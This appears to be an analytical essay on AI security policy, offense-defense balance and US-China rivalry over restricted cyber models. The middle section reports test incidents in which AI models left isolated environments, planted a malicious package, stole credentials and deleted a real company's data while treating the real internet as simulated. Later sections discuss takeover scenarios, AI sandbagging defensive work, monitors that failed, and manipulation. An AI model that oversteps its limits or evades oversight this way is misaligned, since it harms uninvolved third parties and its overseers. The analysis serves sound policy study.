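Ten years later the United States gave other countries a reason for suspicion. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefense projects, one of which had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb without any germs in it. American officials said the work was defensive and legal. Critics replied that the United States would have accused any other country that did the same, and some thought the work broke the convention. It looked worse because two months earlier the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

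Openness doesn't always prevent accusations either. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. The funding program was public, and its purpose was to secure dangerous pathogens and detect disease. Russia asked the UN Security Council for an investigation, but only China voted with it. This openness may not have changed what Russia was willing to claim, but it helped other countries judge the claim.

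### Foreign reactions to the restricted cyber models

AI models that find software flaws can also be used for both defense and attack. People who report a flaw often have to prove it is real by building an exploit, which works on any machine that doesn't have the fix. Restricting such a model to trusted organizations gives defenders a head start, but people without access may not see the restriction as defensive.

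*Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Anthropic's Claude Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in June 2026. He complained that American organizations could use it to look for flaws in Chinese systems, while China wasn't allowed to see it at all. He praised the United States as "astute" for setting up Project Glasswing, and wanted a Chinese equivalent of Mythos so that the two countries could deter each other as nuclear powers do. Zhou's company would benefit from such an effort. That same week, it unveiled two tools that it said could match Mythos (Chen, 2026, *China's 360 unveils AI cybersecurity tools claimed to rival Anthropic's Mythos*).

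Chinese officials seem to share his concern. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In August, people familiar with the matter said officials also questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

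China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made the concern official on September 13 in the journal of the country's internet regulator. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He didn't accuse anyone of having used either model against China. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he also didn't mention China's own hacking.

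American caution is easy to understand after Volt Typhoon. Days before the minister's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Two of its members were apparently undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Each country reasonably fears what the other could do with the model, so neither is likely to be reassured just because the other says it means well.

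In June, the US government made the restrictions look more like national policy by telling Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic believed the government did this because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

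About two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, said in an interview that the curbs on foreign access were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). That may well be true, but a foreign government sees a powerful hacking tool that only American organizations may use, and Washington would give the same explanation if it were building an advantage.

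The order also shut out allies. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it, and still had no access to a newer version. By then Brussels had proposed its own AI cybersecurity plan, which Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) connects to Europe's reliance on American technology. Europeans are presumably more worried that the United States will leave them unprotected than that it will attack them.

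China has also considered limiting foreign access to its best models, including open-weight ones, and its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss this. Such limits would hurt defenders abroad who rely on those models, such as Hugging Face. Z.ai still released the weights of GLM-5.3 after the talks, and any limits may apply only to future models.

The suspicion affected diplomacy too, but didn't prevent it. On August 30 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the United States must prove its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Less than a month later the two governments agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents. Fear of each other's models may have made the channel more attractive.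 The two governments still haven't agreed on rules. In November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Can anyone tell defense from offense?

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who took part in interwar disarmament talks, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis accepts that no definition settles every case. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, but Egypt needed them to cover its 1973 attack on Israel. He still thinks some distinctions are possible, and quotes the British foreign secretary John Simon, who answered that even if the line is blurred, some cases fall clearly on one side or the other.

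Even fortifications can worry neighboring countries. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their foreign policies once German fortifications kept the French army out, since France could then do less to help them. Similarly, a country that patched all its own software but kept exploits for everyone else's could attack with less fear of retaliation. The patches, like interceptors, would be harmless by themselves, but rivals would consider the country's whole arsenal, including the exploits.

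Other scholars doubt that anyone can measure the balance between offense and defense. Jack Levy (1984), in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, found that writers used the idea in so many ways that it was too vague to be useful. Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that general claims about cyberspace are misguided because the costs depend on the skills of the organizations involved. Her main example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. She concludes that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

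Slayton's argument fits what has happened with software repair. Mozilla and a small hospital may face the same attacker with the same AI model, but only Mozilla can fix hundreds of flaws in a month. So it makes little sense to put all of computer security in one column of Jervis's table. The rows are more useful, because a rival can tell a published fix from a hidden exploit without measuring the balance between offense and defense.

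### What makes a defense less alarming

Publishing a fix for a software flaw is more convincing to a rival than promising to behave well, because whoever found the flaw can no longer use it against anyone who installs the fix. If the software is open source, the rival can also inspect the change.

But published fixes don't show which flaws the finder has kept secret. Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws that still have no known patch, and a Chinese official might want to know who else has seen the details.

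Governments are even less open. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws its agencies should disclose. It has said that its agencies told suppliers about 39 zero-days in 2023, but not how many they kept secret. Since 2021 China has required technology suppliers to report newly discovered flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. The rule could speed up repairs, but it could also supply Chinese hackers with exploits, and outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

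Giving Chinese organizations access to Mythos would address the complaint about exclusion, but it would also give them a tool for attack. Sharing only the flaws it finds is safer. An American company can scan open-source software that people in China rely on and report the flaws to the software's maintainers, without giving anyone in China access to the model. Chinese companies can do the same for software that Americans use. Some alarm would remain, since each side could still use its model to search for other flaws in secret.

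Defenses can also calm the side that builds them. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated or attacked has time to see what its rival is doing, so it doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. If a country can restore its electricity within a day of a cyberattack, it can take a week to find out who was responsible. A country that might lose power for months would be under much more pressure to retaliate at once, perhaps against the wrong country.

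## Which AI risks lie beyond one party's defenses?

A country can repair its software, clean its indoor air and screen every DNA order, and still suffer if a laboratory abroad loses control of a dangerous AI system, because it can't fix problems in a rival's laboratory. Its own defenses also can't address several other risks, for different reasons.

| Where the harm comes from | Why one party's defenses don't stop it | Example |
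| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival's laboratory | The defender can't inspect or repair it | A rival loses control of its AI |
| The competition itself | Everyone has a reason to take more risk | A company cuts its safety tests to keep pace |
| The defender's own institutions | The people who do the harm also run the defenses | Officials use AI to seize power |
| Many sensible decisions to rely on AI | There is no attack to block | People can no longer run the economy themselves |
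| A cheap and devastating weapon | One success is enough | A small group builds a weapon that can kill millions |

### Accidents in other people's laboratories

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and described three similar incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

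All four happened during exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

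Anthropic at first thought these were mostly operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did or had any goal beyond the exercise.

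Other developers had similar accidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test, although the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

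The companies that suffered the break-ins had no say in how these tests were run. They could have partly protected themselves, for example by checking new packages before installing them. But Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four of its incidents, and only Anthropic and its partner could provide those. The damage was limited because the models stuck to their exercises. It would be much harder for other people to defend themselves if a more capable system escaped and had aims of its own.

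### Races that reward carelessness

Suppose a company needs four more months to finish testing a new model, and its closest competitor is three months behind. Finishing the tests would lose the company its lead, so it is tempted to skip some, which leaves the competitor less time too. A hospital that has patched all its software is safer from some of the consequences, but its patches don't change either company's reasons for hurrying.

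Governments can fall into the same trap. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it would consider as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, even though doing so also risks everyone else's.

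The risk that some developer will lose control of its AI grows with the number of developers taking that risk. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of losing control, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Developers use similar methods and may fail in similar ways, so the chance could be lower, but not below 10%.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in an AI race would accept risks of 10% or more, much as some people in the Cold War thought nuclear war was better than defeat. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the first atomic bomb test should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

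Anthropic says safety and security have to improve faster than AI's capabilities, and gives this as one reason for supporting a coordinated, verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. Such an approach would require its competitors to take part.

### People who control the defenses

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the people who control it a decisive advantage at home. Those people might be the heads of one company, the leader of a government project or part of the security services. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials willing to obey illegal orders. If AI systems did those jobs, the plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

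Defenses against foreigners don't help here, and some could make matters worse. For example, a government might put one ministry in charge of monitoring every power plant, hospital and telephone network to keep out hackers. Anyone who seized that ministry could then more easily watch opponents and cut them off.

A country can reduce this risk without a rival's agreement by dividing control of its most powerful AI among several institutions, giving courts and legislators access, and building systems that refuse unconstitutional orders. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a race encourages speed and secrecy, which leave less room for such checks. More broadly, they worry that superintelligence may confer more power than any democratic institution can restrain.

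### Losing influence without an attack

Jan Kulveit and colleagues used the term *gradual disempowerment* in 2025 for a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that makes people matter to companies and governments. It can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling.

A hospital might first let an AI system schedule its nurses. The system does this well, so the hospital lets it order drugs, then set the budget, then decide which departments to close. Each step saves money, and competing hospitals do the same. After some years the managers can't follow the system's reasoning or run the hospital without it.

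Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same process for whole economies and armies. Work speeds up until only AI can keep pace, people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. A country acting alone can slow this down at home by keeping people in charge of important decisions and giving them regular practice, as a water company does when its staff learn to open valves by hand. But if human decisions are slower and worse, that country may become poorer and weaker than rivals that don't insist on them.

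### When stopping 99% of attacks isn't enough

Nick Bostrom's 2019 *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless people governed the world very differently. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is inside. Most balls so far have been harmless or a mix of good and bad, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that discovers it. In his best-known example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple household materials.

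Ordinary defenses work badly against a weapon that can kill millions of people in a single attack. If a country stops 99% of attacks, and each attack is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% for ten attacks and 63% for 100. Those odds are tolerable for database theft, which the owner can recover from, but not for an attack on that scale.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post, argues against defensive acceleration, the strategy of building defenses without concentrating power. It argues that spreading AI widely for defense would backfire if even one cheap weapon existed that nobody could defend against. Its candidates for such a weapon include *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might escape the immune system. An attacker can also release two pandemics at once far more cheaply than a country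 can prepare for several, or put a bomb in a shipping container to avoid missile interceptors. The post asserts that the cost of defense rises exponentially with the number of threats but offers no calculation to support this.

The post proposes that the United States and China monopolize the most dangerous AI. It predicts that most people would live well under such a monopoly, because AI would make everything cheap and only a few of those in charge would have to be generous. A reply to the post points out that powerful people may also enjoy dominating others, and that ordinary citizens gained political influence partly because firearms made them dangerous to their rulers. That is a good reason to fear a monopoly, but it doesn't make a cheap superweapon any safer. A central authority with firmer control of such weapons could also do more harm to its own citizens.

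Buterin also rejects universal surveillance as the answer. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take over a central security system and turn it against people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that armor is better where it works, but he notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since it isn't feasible for everyone to wear body armor.

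### The argument that no defense would hold

Superintelligent AI is the most difficult case because it could combine several of these risks. The argument that defenses would fail against it has five premises:

1. Somebody builds an AI far more capable than people, possibly within a few years.
2. It gets so far ahead that other AI systems can't match it.
3. It has goals that conflict with human survival, and its developers don't find out in time.
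4. It needs only one method of attack that works.
5. The defenders can't build and install good enough defenses before it attacks.

The second premise depends mainly on AI speeding up AI research. If an AI can do the work of a leading researcher, its developer can run thousands of copies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one. A developer with a six-month lead would then be five years ahead at today's rate of progress. An 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin describes a worse version, in which one group makes a sudden discovery and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

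The 2026 incidents give the third premise some support, because they involved misbehavior that Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. But none of the models in these incidents had long-term plans against anyone.

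Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who commented on Kokotajlo's post, defends the last two premises. He argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any that people can anticipate and prepare for. The defenders would also be relying on AI to invent their defenses, and if the best systems were all working together against them, those systems could do the job badly on purpose.

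Defenses that need heavy equipment can also take years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first submarine in a new American class meant to help deter nuclear attack. Construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated weapons research, an opponent might find several ways to defeat the submarine before it entered service.

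All five premises have to be true for the argument to work. Buterin mostly attacks the second and the fifth.

### If there isn't time to build defenses

In *d/acc*, Buterin takes up the objection that AI could reach human level in three years and superintelligence three years later. Air filters, secure software and better vaccines might take decades to spread. He accepts that in this case people would have to slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones.

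Buterin's first choice is legal liability for those who use AI, offer it as a service or develop it. He thinks users are the best target because they decide what the AI does, but many couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so companies would have to share the responsibility. One country can pass such a law alone, but it probably wouldn't apply to that country's armed forces, and Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

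If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and spare another's.

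This is a form of mutual adoption, because countries would have to agree on who signs, and chips without the control would have to be rare. Buterin calls both ideas temporary stopgaps, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. He has therefore accepted much of the objection. If superintelligence is only a few years away, no single country can provide the time his defenses need.

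### If defenders have strong AI too

Buterin's July 2025 essay replies to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen engineered germs in 2030 and activates them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

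He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3 and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. Without vaccination, someone with measles infects about 15 others on average. The three measures would lower that to about 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink.

If the better air reached only half of the places where people catch the disease, its effect would fall from a factor of 4 to 1.6, and the total from 18 to about 7. Each measles case would then lead to about two others, and the outbreak would keep growing. But Buterin thinks imperfect protection can still help, because a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position and a lot to lose.

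Buterin is more confident about software, because developers could use powerful AI to find the flaws in a program before releasing it. He argues that if a hundred million superintelligent programmers can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. That is a fair objection to anyone who assumes attackers have unlimited skill and defenders almost none. But his whole argument holds only if the leading AI hasn't already hacked everyone's defenses, taken control of local security forces or persuaded people that they don't need protection.

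Kokotajlo doubts that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist. In his scenario, nobody learns how to make AI reliably loyal, and the leading company absorbs its rivals or drives them out of business. Even if a trustworthy competitor survived, he thinks a six-month lag would probably be fatal. The AI researcher Tom Davidson replies that the lag might not matter much, because installing physical infrastructure takes years and an AI takeover would too.

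Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether people would notice an AI that was deliberately bad at designing defenses. Davidson suggests asking it for the 50 most promising projects and asking human experts for their own list. It would be suspicious if the AI left out a good idea that the experts had. Kokotajlo expects the AI to fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. People already disagree about which projects matter most, so the omission wouldn't prove anything.

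Davidson's test would catch only ideas that experts can think of themselves, but it takes few resources, and a company could start using it now. The larger disagreement is about the speed of AI research. Today, open-weight models trail the best models by about half a year in hacking, and a defender with a slightly weaker model can still do useful work. If AI research became ten times as fast, a half-year lag would be a far greater disadvantage.

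### Protecting people from persuasion

An AI that can talk people into helping it may not need germs or hacking. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, worries that AI favors manipulation over defense against it. A developer can fairly easily train an AI to manipulate people because it is easy to measure whether the target has adopted the desired belief. Training a defender is harder because nobody has a reliable way to tell manipulation from useful information. People could refuse to listen to anyone, but then they would also stop learning from others.

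Buterin proposes giving everyone a personal AI that runs on their own device and serves their interests. A person facing a brilliant persuader would then have an adviser almost as brilliant. One early example is Taiwan's Message Checker app, which checks links and rumors on the user's phone. Because it would be hard to equip everyone in time, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies.

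Such an adviser should work well against fraud, because developers can train it on cases where the victim clearly lost money. Dai's worry still applies to political and moral arguments. If an AI slowly changes what a voter cares about, the voter may be glad of the change, and there is no obvious test of whether the adviser should have stepped in. People can sometimes notice that an argument feels wrong and stop to think. Dai accepts that this often protects them from one another, but he doubts that it would protect them from far stronger persuaders.

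Some people have developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. The example suggests that defenses won't appear just because the technology for them exists, though it doesn't show that such a tool is impossible.

### Threatening sabotage

If one country can't defend itself against a rival's superintelligence, it could try to stop the rival from building one. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would do this anyway. They call the standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state knows that its rivals will disable any AI project that threatens to give it complete dominance, so it doesn't attempt one.

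A state would begin with espionage. It could then secretly damage a rival's training runs, openly attack data centers or their power supply with malware, and finally bomb them. The target would find it hard to protect itself. Building a large data center underground takes three to five times as long as usual and could push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

MAIM needs no treaty to begin, but it is coercion, so it doesn't count as a unilateral defense. It also depends heavily on what the rival knows and believes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word." A leader who hasn't understood the threat may start a forbidden project, or may mistake sabotage for the start of a war.

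Spies also have to see the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. Suppose a project needs four months to get from the first visible warning to superintelligence, and a rival needs six to confirm the warning and act. The rival's sabotage would come two months too late. If the rival attacked at the first suspicion instead, it would sometimes hit data centers doing ordinary work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related requirement, that outsiders can detect some stage of AI progress at which stopping a project still prevents superintelligence.

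*Against racing to AGI* suggests that even in a stable standoff, states would want AI systems that strongly favor their own side and police its rivals, and that these traits may make the systems more likely to seek power.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by repeating the original claim that no capable state would let a rival gain an unbeatable lead without acting. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone approves, so it is better to make the situation stable. This is a strong reply if they are right about the temptation, but their remedies require cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make clear which actions would provoke which response, agree not to fortify their data centers, and accept inspections so that nobody bombs a center running an ordinary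 chatbot. MAIM can start without an agreement, but an agreement would make it much less dangerous.

### A race that neither side should want

Katzke and Futerman start from the same fear but conclude that, if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state that races toward it risks a war with a frightened rival, loss of control and a coup at home. If the rival has a good spy service, it is less likely to attack but more able to catch up by stealing the research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

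For these reasons Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs for the United States follow, and China's mirror them.

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 2 | 1 |

As with the hospital and the clinic when protection cost 16, there are two stable outcomes, and both sides prefer the same one. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give each side enough confidence to hold back.

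That conclusion depends on the table's value of 2 for winning the race. If American leaders put it at 9, they would hold back only if they were more than 50% sure that China would too. If they put it above 10, they would race even if they were certain that China wouldn't, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who trusts his engineers and isn't worried about a coup could easily put it that high. The paper makes a good case that the true value is low, but the outcome depends on whether both governments believe it.

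### What a developer can do alone

A developer can at least avoid being the one that causes the accident. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic isolated its test environments better, added monitors that can block a model while it is acting, and set conditions for outside partners who test its models without the usual safeguards. It could take these steps without waiting for competitors to do the same.

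Restraint is worth much less if somebody can steal the model. Spies stole secrets even from the Manhattan Project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to let someone spy on most AI companies. Fixing such flaws therefore helps keep dangerous models away from people who would be less careful with them.

A developer can also publish what it learns about safety. Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, and gave METR, an independent AI evaluator, wide access to investigate all four incidents. OpenAI's openness had helped Anthropic find its own mistakes, because Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed what had happened at Hugging Face. Buterin warns that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so some findings are riskier to publish than others.

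In the earlier example, five developers each had a 10% chance of losing control, and the total risk was 41%. If one developer quits and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 34%. If it instead stays and publishes a method that halves the risk for everyone, the total falls to 23%. Even if only three of the five use the method, the total is 31%, which is still lower than if one had quit. The numbers are invented, but safety research resembles a software patch in that one good result can serve every developer that adopts it. If the method delays each release by a month, the developers under the most pressure to hurry are the least likely to use it.
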